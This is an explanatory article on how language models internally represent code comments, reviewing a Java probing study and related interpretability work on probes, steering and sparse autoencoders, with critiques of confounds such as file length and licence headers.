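# How code comments are represented inside language models, and what changing that representation does to programming tasks

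## Code comments and how a language model represents them

A code comment is a note that a programmer leaves in a program's source code for human readers. It has no effect on what the program does, but large language models that read and write code receive it with the rest of the text. Researchers have begun to study whether a model's internal numbers reflect the presence of comments, and how altering those numbers affects the model's work. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) is the only study devoted to this topic, and it used Java code and three closely related models.

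### Comments in a Java program

The method below averages a list of sensor readings. It contains one comment of each type that Imani and colleagues distinguish.

```java
/**
 * Returns the average of the positive readings,
 * or 0 if there are none.
 */
static double averagePositive(double[] readings) {
    double sum = 0;
    int count = 0;
    // Sensors report -1 when they are offline,
    // so negative readings must stay out
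    // of the average.
    for (double r : readings) {
        if (r > 0) {
            sum += r;
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count == 0 ? 0 : sum / count; // avoid dividing by zero
}
```

The block at the top is a Javadoc comment, which describes the whole method. The three lines about offline sensors form a multiline comment, which is a run of consecutive one-line comments. The note after the last statement is an inline comment. An inline comment can also stand on its own line, or sit between `/*` and `*/` on a single line.

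The Java language definition, Oracle's *Chapter 3. Lexical Structure*, recognises only two kinds of comment: text between `/*` and `*/`, and text from `//` to the end of the line. By convention, a documentation comment starts with `/**`, according to Runestone Academy's *Section A.1 Comments*. Imani and colleagues count any multi-line comment between `/*` and `*/` as Javadoc, even without the second opening asterisk. Oracle's archived Java coding conventions allow ordinary block comments of that form inside methods too, so the "Javadoc" class in *Inside Out* may include some comments that document no method or class.

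The example computes the same averages without its comments. The Java compiler discards comments and white space before it analyses the grammar of a program. A language model has no such step, and comments may give it information that the code leaves out. The executable lines above don't show that −1 means "offline". Vitale and colleagues (2026) give a real case in which a method lacks a call that announces a change in the data about nearby devices. Only the comment mentions this requirement, so neither a person nor a model could find the bug from the code alone.

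Comments do not always help. Imani and colleagues list earlier experiments with mixed results. Removing comments improved most models' performance on a test of understanding long code. In unit-test generation, wrong comments considerably worsened results, while missing comments had little effect. Because these experiments change the text and measure the output, they don't show whether the model responds to the words of a particular comment or to a more general internal signal that the code has comments.

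### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Java's definition uses the same term for the pieces that remain after the compiler discards the comments, but a model's tokens include the comments. The model receives the comment about offline sensors as a string of tokens, in the same format as `sum += r;`.

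The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models in *Inside Out* have 64. At each layer every token gets a new vector, its hidden state. A layer computes this by adding to what was there before, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) expresses in a formula equivalent to this one:

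$$h_{i,\ell+1} = h_{i,\ell} + a_{i,\ell} + m_{i,\ell}$$

Here $h_{i,\ell}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at token position $i$. The term $a_{i,\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from positions 1 to $i$. The term $m_{i,\ell}$ comes from a small network that works on position $i$ alone.

This running sum is called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes it as the communication channel between layers, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) pictures parallel streams, one for each token position. If an early layer adds information about a comment to the stream, later layers can read it. Experimenters can also influence later layers by adding a vector to the stream, just as a layer adds its output.

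Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the example, the hidden state at the name `averagePositive` can carry information about the Javadoc above it but not about the inline comment on the last statement. Imani and colleagues represent the whole input by the last token's hidden state at each layer, because only that token, the closing brace in the example, comes after everything else. The last token is still a closing brace if the comments are removed, so any difference between the two hidden states must come from the text before it.

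The last token has access to the whole input, but its hidden state need not preserve all of it. Results can depend heavily on which token's hidden state is read. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* for another property of code, the role of a variable, such as accumulating a total. They edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then checked how often a classifier scored the original above the edited version. At one of the layers they tested, the classifiers ranked 49.5 to 59.4 percent of pairs correctly when reading at the variable's name, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 79.0 to 91.5 percent when reading at the end of the statement. In an assignment, the expression that settles the role usually comes after the name, so a left-to-right model has not yet processed it when it reaches the name.

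### A concept as a direction

Each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most work on concepts inside language models assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving a point along one direction makes it more like commented code and moving it the opposite way makes it less so. This assumption, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, draws largely on an older observation that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025. A large share of those papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

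*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that neural networks can easily process features that lie along a line, because they consist largely of operations that preserve straight lines. This is a reason to expect models to represent features as directions. But the paper also says it is almost certainly false that every feature is a clean and universal direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The presence of comments is a yes-or-no property with no such cycle, so it is more likely to be represented by a single direction, though this doesn't prove that it is.

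How one defines the concept also matters. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that looked for black and white pieces in its hidden states reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while those that looked for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99 percent. "Any comment", "Javadoc" and "inline comment" are likewise separate concepts, so evidence that a model represents one does not show that it represents the others.

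Lee and colleagues propose that every such claim should name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. A feature $f$ is then linearly represented at layer $\ell$, over a collection of inputs $D$, if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W h_\ell(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

For comments, $x$ is a piece of Java code, $h_\ell(x)$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $y_f(x)$ indicates whether the code has a comment. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus the accuracy of a linear classifier, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum error rate allowed. In *Inside Out*, $D$ consists of Java files from ten popular Apache projects, each in one version with comments and one without.

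Saying that a model "has a comment concept" means that at a certain layer, on files of a certain kind, a flat boundary separates the commented versions from the stripped ones with few errors. This doesn't establish whether the model understands what comments are for, or that the direction stands only for comments. Commented files are longer than their stripped versions and contain more English prose, and either difference could account for some of the separation. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which applies similar methods to the security of generated code, warns that example pairs meant to differ in one concept can accidentally differ in others too.

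Comments are also easy to find in the input, since a text search for `//` and `/*` would catch nearly all of them. It would be surprising if 64 layers of processing had removed all information about them, so high classifier accuracy is a modest finding. Accuracy alone does not support Imani and colleagues' conclusion that models break source code down into meaningful components such as code and comments.

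### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier, here usually logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's hidden states. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, pointing towards the examples that have the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It learns without labels, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes with unknown labels. After training, researchers have to search the features for any that respond to comments.

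Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs in order to change its output, whereas probes and SAEs only read those states. Imani and colleagues shift the hidden states of comment-free code along the CAV until the probe classifies them as "comment", which they call concept activation. For concept deactivation, they shift the hidden states of commented code the opposite way until the probe classifies them as "no comment".

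Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Python snippets in which a comment or a name contradicts the code.

A direction that works for reading a property from a model's representation may not work for steering the model. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point for image models, where a linear classifier can separate two classes even when no consistent direction would turn one into the other.

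### Detection, use and benefit

It is easy to confuse whether an observer can detect comments from the hidden states, whether the model's own computation depends on that signal, and whether that dependence produces better code, but a yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

Studies of other concepts show how much the information a probe can detect may differ from the information a model uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing was popular between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in neural networks, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that show the objects, but patching those positions no longer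 affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little from them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the SAE features that align with a truth probe also drive the answers of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference shrank, with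 12.2 percent flipped for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. In this case, the probe-only features had some effect on the answer, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features drive it.

Changing a model's representations can also change the code it writes without making that code more correct. Vasson and colleagues added role-related directions to the hidden states of small models as the models wrote short Python programs. The programs often took on the intended variable role, but they became less correct. When the researchers counted only changes that came with passing tests, the role-related directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. A comment signal might likewise make a model's code look more like documented code without changing its error rate.

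### How much research exists

There is little research on how language models represent comments. *Inside Out* dates from December 2025, and Imani and colleagues presented it in April 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. It studies three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which specialises in code, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers. All three belong to one family, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be. The researchers chose this family partly because its coding model ranked fourth on a programming leaderboard in November 2024. They used versions compressed to 4 bits per weight because the full versions did not fit on their single graphics processor. The method also needs access to hidden states, which rules out models that outsiders can reach only through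 a company's service. As of December 2026, no follow-up seems to have repeated the work on another model family or programming language.

Other evidence comes from work on related questions. Public SAE dictionaries contain scattered features that respond to comments. Abdelsalam and colleagues studied misleading comments and names in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 45 sets of snippets. They describe their work as among the first to apply causal methods of this kind in software engineering. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) covers 88 models, but it examines only the text of the comments they write, not their hidden states.

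## Training a classifier to detect comments in hidden states

Imani and colleagues first tested whether simple classifiers could tell commented Java files from uncommented ones using only the hidden state at the end of each file. They could, with high accuracy, but the published tests don't show which differences between the files the classifiers depend on.

### Building pairs of files

The researchers defined four concepts: comments of any kind, and each of the three types. They based all four definitions on a comment's form, regardless of its wording or purpose.

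The data came from the Java files in the ten Apache repositories with the most stars. Nirjas, a Python tool that came out of work on detecting software licences, found and sorted the comments. One of its developers describes writing separate logic for single-line comments, multi-line comments and continuous single lines in *A full report on my Google Summer of Code 2020 work with FOSSology*. These classes match the inline, Javadoc and multiline types.

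The data contained 69,610 records with comments of any kind, 34,476 with Javadoc, 25,564 with inline comments and 9,327 with multiline comments. The three types add up to 69,367, only 243 short of the total, which suggests that the general set pools the three type-specific sets. If each record were a file, the sum should be well over the total, because a file with both Javadoc and inline comments would count twice. Imani and colleagues don't explain the count.

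The stripped version of a file has no comments when the concept is comments in general, and is missing only comments of the type being studied when the concept is a single type. In the sensor example above, the Javadoc pair would be the full method and a copy without the opening block but with the other two comments.

Each file appears twice, once labeled "comment" and once labeled "no comment", so a probe cannot predict the label from the file's subject, author, project or coding style. It can only use features that change when the comments are removed. The researchers also sampled and split the data by record, which should keep both versions of a file together in either the training set or the test set.

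Files from the same ten projects appear in both the training and test sets. When Vasson and colleagues split their own code collection, they kept copied and near-identical files in the same set. Imani and colleagues describe no such step, so some test files may closely resemble training files. The pairing reduces this problem because a near-copy in the training set also has both labels, but it does not help when a project repeats text across its comments.

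### A probe at every layer

The researchers ran each version through a model and saved the last token's hidden state at each of the 64 layers. At every layer they trained a separate logistic regression, using the default settings of the scikit-learn library. For a hidden state $e$, the probe computes

$$P_c(e) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top e + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)} .$$

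The vector $w$ has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state, and $b$ is a single number. Training adjusts both so that $P_c$ is close to 1 for versions with the concept and close to 0 for versions without it. The probe predicts "comment" when $P_c$ is above 0.5.

As a made-up two-dimensional example of the arithmetic, let $w = (1.5, -2)$ and $b = -0.5$. Suppose the commented version of a file has the hidden state $(2, 0.5)$ and the stripped version has $(1, 1.5)$.

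- For the commented version, $w^\top e + b = 3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82.
- For the stripped version, $w^\top e + b = 1.5 - 3 - 0.5 = -2$, and the sigmoid of −2 is about 0.12.

The probe classifies both correctly. Dividing $w$ by its length, which is 2.5, gives the CAV, $(0.6, -0.8)$.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, many more than the number of training examples in this study. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels are. High accuracy on the training files is therefore very weak evidence that the probe can detect comments. The useful measure is its accuracy on files it was not trained on.

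For each concept, the researchers drew a random sample of $S = 2N$ records and set aside $N$ of them as a fixed test set. They chose $N$ as a "statistically significant" sample size at 95 percent confidence with a 5 percent margin of error. The standard survey formula for that choice, with $R$ records to draw from, is

$$N = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/R}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384 .$$

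The sample-size formula gives about 382 records for comments in general and 369 for multiline comments. Counting both versions of each file, this agrees with the stated sample sizes of $750 \pm 14$. Pollsters use this formula to decide how many people to survey. It does not determine how many training examples a probe needs, but it does give a test set of reasonable size. With about 760 test examples, the sampling error is roughly ±1.5 percentage points at 95 percent accuracy and ±2.6 points at 84 percent.

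The training set grew in steps from 1 percent to half of $S$. If a probe does well after training on only a few examples, the two groups must lie far apart in a consistent direction. Imani and colleagues therefore treat this as a sign that the model encodes the concept strongly.

### Accuracy with few and many examples

The accuracies below are medians over the 64 layers. The training sizes are those the researchers reported.

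| Concept | Smallest training set | Larger training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any comment | 97% in the reasoning model, the highest of the three | above 90% in all three models with "15 example pairs" |
| Javadoc | not stated | 96% in the code model with "76 pairs" |
| Inline | 52% | 84% with all the training data |
| Multiline | 63% | 84% with all the training data |

Imani and colleagues describe 15 pairs as 5 percent of the full training set, but that set holds about 380 pairs, and 5 percent of it would be 19. The numbers 15 and 76 match 1 percent and 5 percent of the roughly 1,520 individual file versions in a whole sample. The "15 pairs" are therefore probably 15 single versions, or seven to eight pairs, and the "76 pairs" are probably 76 versions, or about 38 pairs. Either way, the probes needed very little data to detect comments in general.

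Readers also can't separate the effect of comment type from the effect of the model using the printed numbers alone, because the researchers, to save space, show the results for each type in only one representative model. The Javadoc result comes from the code model, while their wording suggests that the inline and multiline results come from the general and reasoning models. They report that trends were similar across models and put the full results in a supplement.

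Imani and colleagues conclude that the models encode Javadoc most robustly, and suggest that the models are more sensitive to "semantically rich documentation" than to simpler comments. A simpler explanation is that a Javadoc block is usually much longer than an inline comment, so removing all the Javadoc from a file changes much more of the input. Any effect on the hidden states that grows with the amount of deleted text would make Javadoc the easiest type to detect.

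### Length, English prose and licence headers

The last token's hidden state may well carry information about the extra length of a commented file. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained left-to-right models without the usual component that marks each token's position. Probes could still recover the position from the hidden states. The researchers conjecture that a model can estimate how many tokens come before a given one because tokens cannot attend to later ones. At the last token, that number is the length of the input.

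File length alone would not detect comments very well, because files vary so much in length. Suppose that stripping all comments halves a file, and that the logarithm of file length is normally distributed, with about two thirds of files within a factor of 2.7 of the median length. The best length cut-off would then correctly classify only about 64 percent of versions as commented or stripped, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If stripping inline comments shortened a file by 5 percent, the cut-off would classify 51 percent correctly.

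These proportions are invented, but they suggest that the 84 percent for inline comments is harder to explain by length than the much higher figures for Javadoc. Length could still have a subtler effect, because the hidden state might combine the total length with the amount of code, and a file that is long for the amount of code it contains probably has comments.

A more serious possibility is that the classifier detects English prose rather than comments. Stripping comments from a typical Java file removes most of its full sentences, so a direction that separates code mixed with English from plain code would score well on all four concepts. That direction would also respond to a long error message inside a string, and it might not respond to a commented-out line of code.

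Licence headers could matter most for the Javadoc result. Source files in Apache projects usually open with a notice like this one:

```java
/*
 * Licensed to the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) ...
 */
package org.apache.example;
```

The licence notice starts with `/*`, ends with `*/` and runs over several lines, so it meets the study's definition of Javadoc. Nirjas was built partly to extract licence text from comments. Imani and colleagues do not mention licence headers, and their definition does not exclude them.

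If the headers counted as Javadoc, nearly every Javadoc example would contain almost the same text in the same place, and nearly every stripped copy would lack it. A probe could learn that difference from very few pairs, which would match the researchers' result for Javadoc. The resulting direction would have little to do with documentation of classes and methods. A quick check would be to count all the Java files in the ten repositories, since a total close to 34,476 would suggest that almost every file qualified as having "Javadoc", as expected if the headers were included. A better check would be to remove the headers from both versions and train the probes again.

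### Replacing comments instead of deleting them

Researchers can separate these explanations by putting something else where the comment was. The comment about offline sensors could, for example, become an unused string with the same words:

```java
// Sensors report -1 when they are offline.
String unused = "Sensors report -1 when they are offline.";
```

The string keeps the English and roughly the same length but is no longer a comment. The table lists this change and others. Each new version would be run through the researchers' existing probes, without further training.

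| Version of the file | Comment | English sentences | About the original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| Stripped | no | no | no |
| Comment text in unused strings | no | yes | yes |
| Old code in place of the comment text | yes | no | yes |
| Stripped, with extra working code | no | no | yes |

A probe that detects comments should classify the original and the version with old code inside the comments as "comment", and the rest as "no comment". If it gives the version with unused strings a high probability, it is responding to prose. If it gives the stripped file with extra code a high probability, it is more likely responding to length. Imani and colleagues report no test of this kind.

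Vasson and colleagues went further in this direction by probing for variable roles. They paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it, in the same programming language and with similar surface characteristics where possible. They also trained two classifiers on text alone, one using short character sequences from the variable's name and the other using sequences from the code before it. The probes on hidden states beat both text classifiers for every role and model, which is evidence that the hidden states hold information beyond spelling. When they replaced the variable names in 100 test pairs per role with neutral ones, the probes' scores dropped by only 0.006 to 0.017, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

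A text-only comparison of this kind is less useful for comments. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar one, a classifier based on sequences of three to five characters, to see how much of a probe's success comes from surface text. On a Java file, such a classifier could score close to 100 percent by detecting the comment markers. No probe could beat that by much, so researchers need the replacement tests to show that the models have an abstract comment concept.

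### Adjusting for length after the fact

When researchers cannot match lengths in advance, they can remove the effect of length from the hidden states by calculation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this for code correctness rather than comments. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. A logistic regression then predicted from that state whether the model's first program would pass its tests.

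Prompt length was a confound because it already predicted success better than chance, so Di Cicco adjusted for it in four steps. Di Cicco measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

1. Split the tasks at random into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
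2. On the training tasks, fit a straight line for each of the 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state, predicting the value in that dimension from the number of tokens in the prompt.
3. Subtract the line's prediction from every hidden state, in training and test tasks alike.
4. Train and test the probe on what is left.

For task $i$ with $n_i$ prompt tokens, the adjusted value in dimension $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = h_{ij} - (\alpha_j + \beta_j n_i),$$

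where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. If the line has intercept 0.1 and slope 0.002, a prompt of 500 tokens has an expected value of 1.1. When the actual value is 1.4, the probe receives only the remaining 0.3.

Over 50 random splits, the probe reached a mean AUC of 0.881 before the adjustment for prompt length and 0.842 after it, so length accounts for a small part of the original score. A classifier given only prompt length reached 0.657. The adjustment removes only linear effects, so nonlinear ones could remain. To check how much length could contribute in any form, Di Cicco also predicted success from prompt length with a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. None exceeded 0.657, so leftover information about length could hardly produce an AUC of 0.842 by itself.

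*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used probes to separate plausible claims about research methods from specious ones, which were systematically shorter. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.81 when the training and test claims came from the same domains. Removing a length direction from the hidden states lowered the probe's average AUC across domains from 0.92 to 0.79. Much of the signal survived, but the drop was about three times as large as in Di Cicco's case.

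Removing a single direction is also a weaker adjustment than Di Cicco's, which removes any straight-line relation between length and each dimension of the training data. Information about position can be spread across many directions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that an attempt to remove the one direction that best predicts a token's position in the small model Llama-3.2-1B reduced the effect of position under study by only 3 percent. Switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, reduced it by 17 percent.

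Adjusting for length after the fact has a further drawback for comments, because adding a comment necessarily makes a file longer, whereas prompt length and program correctness are only correlated in Di Cicco's data. Subtracting the effect of length would therefore also subtract part of any real comment signal. A poor score after the adjustment would be hard to interpret, though a good one would still be informative. Replacing comments with text of equal length avoids the problem.

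### Random labels and untrained models

Another worry about probes is that they may learn their labels by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. Their probes predicted the grammatical category of each word, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. As Barez and colleagues put it in a formula, the selectivity of a probe is

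$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real categories and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the more flexible probe was much better at memorising the random categories. This supports Imani and colleagues' choice of simple logistic regression. Hewitt and Liang also found that smaller training sets made probes for grammatical categories more selective, so the good results from a few pairs are unlikely to come from memorisation.

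Later researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control labels are unlike natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends partly on the model's hidden states, not only on the probe.

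The simplest random-label control, which gives each file a random label, would add almost nothing for comments because the test files would be new to the probe and it could only guess. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) found this with Java and Python programs with randomised names, where control accuracy stayed near chance throughout. An accuracy of 97 percent on comments would become a selectivity of about 47 points after subtracting the control's accuracy of about 50 percent.

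A more useful control shuffles the labels only among examples that share the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a text. Such a probe might detect only the position and predict the usual success rate there. The control shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between the hidden states and the labels. All 50 of the main probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. To test a comment classifier the same way, researchers could sort the file versions into narrow bands of length and shuffle the labels within each band. A classifier that depends on length alone would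 do no better than its control.

Another baseline is to train the same probes on the same files, using a network of the same design with random weights. If these probes also detect comments well, the result owes little to what the real model learned from its training data. This could easily happen here, because even with random weights, attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into the last one, and the tokens in `//` or a licence notice might leave a detectable trace. Imani and colleagues report neither this baseline nor any control with random labels. Without the baseline, even accurate probes are not enough evidence for the phrase "learned concept".

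### Whether the three types are distinct

The study's second main claim is that models represent Javadoc, inline and multiline comments as distinct concepts. However, each probe only classified files as containing one type of comment or as copies without that type, so none had to distinguish one type from another.

A model with only one concept of comments could produce results similar to the study's. Its hidden state would contain a single number for the total amount of comment text and nothing about the type. Removing Javadoc would lower that number a lot, and removing inline comments would lower it a little. Three separate probes could each learn to detect the drop, with high accuracy for Javadoc and lower accuracy for the other types.

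A direct test would present the types against each other. The same sentence can take all three forms:

```java
/*
 * Negative readings mean the sensor is offline.
 */

// Negative readings mean
// the sensor is offline.

// Negative readings mean the sensor is offline.
```

The same text can be written as a Javadoc comment, a multiline comment and an inline comment, as the study defines them, with little difference in length. Researchers could then train a single probe to tell the three types apart. If it succeeded on new files, the types would be distinguishable by something other than their content. Researchers could also apply the Javadoc probe to pairs that differ only in inline comments. High accuracy would suggest that the two types share a direction.

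Gorgone and Carcassi trained probes to choose among eight data types, such as whole number, text, or list of whole numbers, and tabulated which types the probes mistook for which. Within Java, the probes for a function's argument were almost perfect in both models tested. In Python code without type annotations, the probes often identified a value as a list more reliably than they identified what the list contained. A similar table for comments might show that probes distinguish block comments from line comments but confuse inline comments with multiline ones, which differ only in whether a further `//` line follows.

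The same researchers also gave variables misleading names, so a whole number might have a name that suggests text. For Java, selectivity fell from 87 to 74 in CodeLlama-7B and from 87 to 71 in SantaCoder-1.1B, out of a possible 87.5. This suggests that the hidden states did contain type information, but that it was partly tied to the names. A similar test for comments would put typical Javadoc wording, such as "Returns the", into an inline comment and check which probe responds.

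### Which token to read

Imani and colleagues read the hidden state at each file's last token. This makes comments harder to detect in one respect, because any information about a comment must have reached that token from an earlier position, sometimes hundreds of lines back. An average over all tokens would include the comments' own tokens, so a probe could succeed by detecting that some of them are English words.

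The last token is not always the most informative, however. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with an average over a program's tokens. Their method scored four candidate programs by their hidden states and succeeded when the correct one scored highest, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the average succeeded 71 to 77 percent of the time across the four models tested, and the last token only 48 to 54 percent. On the HumanEval benchmark, the last token did better, with 65 to 75 percent compared with 50 to 64 percent for the average. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend choosing the token separately for each model and benchmark, using data kept apart from the final test.

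A low accuracy at the last token is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a type of comment. The 84 percent accuracy for inline comments may partly reflect information that fades between the comment and the end of the file. To test this, researchers could place a comment at a known point and train probes on each code token after it. How quickly accuracy falls with distance would show how far past the comment the information persists. Because position varies in such a test, researchers would also need to put the same comment at several places in the file, or shuffle labels within each position as a control.

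Small technical choices can also affect which token the probe receives. After a reviewer's question, Gorgone and Carcassi discovered that their software had split a marker token into four pieces for CodeLlama. Correcting this raised their probes' accuracy.

### Code outside the training pairs

The published accuracies all come from Apache files from which Imani and colleagues automatically removed the comments. They then use the same probes on programs from other collections, both to steer the models and to compare readings across ten tasks. High accuracy on the Apache files does not guarantee that a probe's direction works on other programs.

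Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs of programs that differed only in one small bug, hoping these pairs would yield a purer direction for correctness. On BigCodeBench, the direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3 percent accuracy. When used to pick the correct program from four independent attempts at the same tasks, it succeeded only 19.6 percent of the time, below the chance rate of 25 percent. A direction derived from ordinary correct and failed programs succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. Rewriting the faulty programs to vary their surface form did not help.

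The comment study also uses pairs of files that differ only in their comments. A direction that separates a file from its stripped copy may not separate code that programmers wrote with comments from code they wrote without any. Code written without comments may also have shorter methods or more descriptive names, and stripping comments from a file doesn't reproduce those differences.

A probe can also rank examples well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. When Vasson and colleagues tested their probes on programs edited to remove a variable's role, the probes ranked 81 to 88 percent of pairs correctly but, at the fixed cut-off, still classified 68 to 71 percent of the edited versions as having the role. The comment probes could show a similar shift on unfamiliar code, with every probability too high or too low. A reading of 0.7 would then mean something different on a benchmark program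 than on an Apache file. Testing the probes on the commented and stripped versions of the benchmark programs, which the researchers already had, would reveal such a shift.

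## Finding comment features with sparse autoencoders

A probe for comments finds a single direction, which may partly reflect English prose or licence text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions, which researchers can search for one that is active on comments and little else. Such a direction would be better evidence that the model represents comments specifically. Public SAE dictionaries contain several features labelled as comment features, but there is little published evidence that the labels are right.

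### How a sparse autoencoder works

Research on internal units that respond to comments predates today's language models. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks that read text one character at a time and store information in memory cells. For code, they used 6.2 million characters of the Linux kernel. Some individual cells turned on "inside strings or comments", and some kept track of quotes or comment blocks for well over 100 characters, although the training signal could not reach back that far. The phrase "strings or comments" suggests that the first group of cells did not distinguish between the two, and so would have failed the unused-string test described above.

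Single units in modern language models are often harder to interpret. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two layers, an encoder and a decoder:

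$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ of one token into a long list $z$ of feature activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. In the simplest version, it zeroes negative values. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, zero every value below a threshold learned for each feature. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of the directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its activation. For Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries hold 16,384 features. In one of them, for layer 7, about 69 features are active per token on average.

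Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt hidden state is from the original. The second adds up the activations, so it penalises descriptions that use many features or large values, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Gemma Scope penalises the number of active features instead.

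As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the hidden state is $(1.3, 1.5)$. The first two directions rebuild it exactly, with activations 1.3 and 1.5. The third alone, with activation 1.98, gives the slightly inaccurate $(1.19, 1.58)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact description has a loss of $0.1 \times 2.8 = 0.28$, all from the sparsity penalty. The approximate one has a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.198, for a loss of about 0.22, so training favours the single feature. If commented code often moves hidden states in one particular direction, the SAE can achieve a lower loss by devoting a feature to that direction than by rebuilding it from several others.

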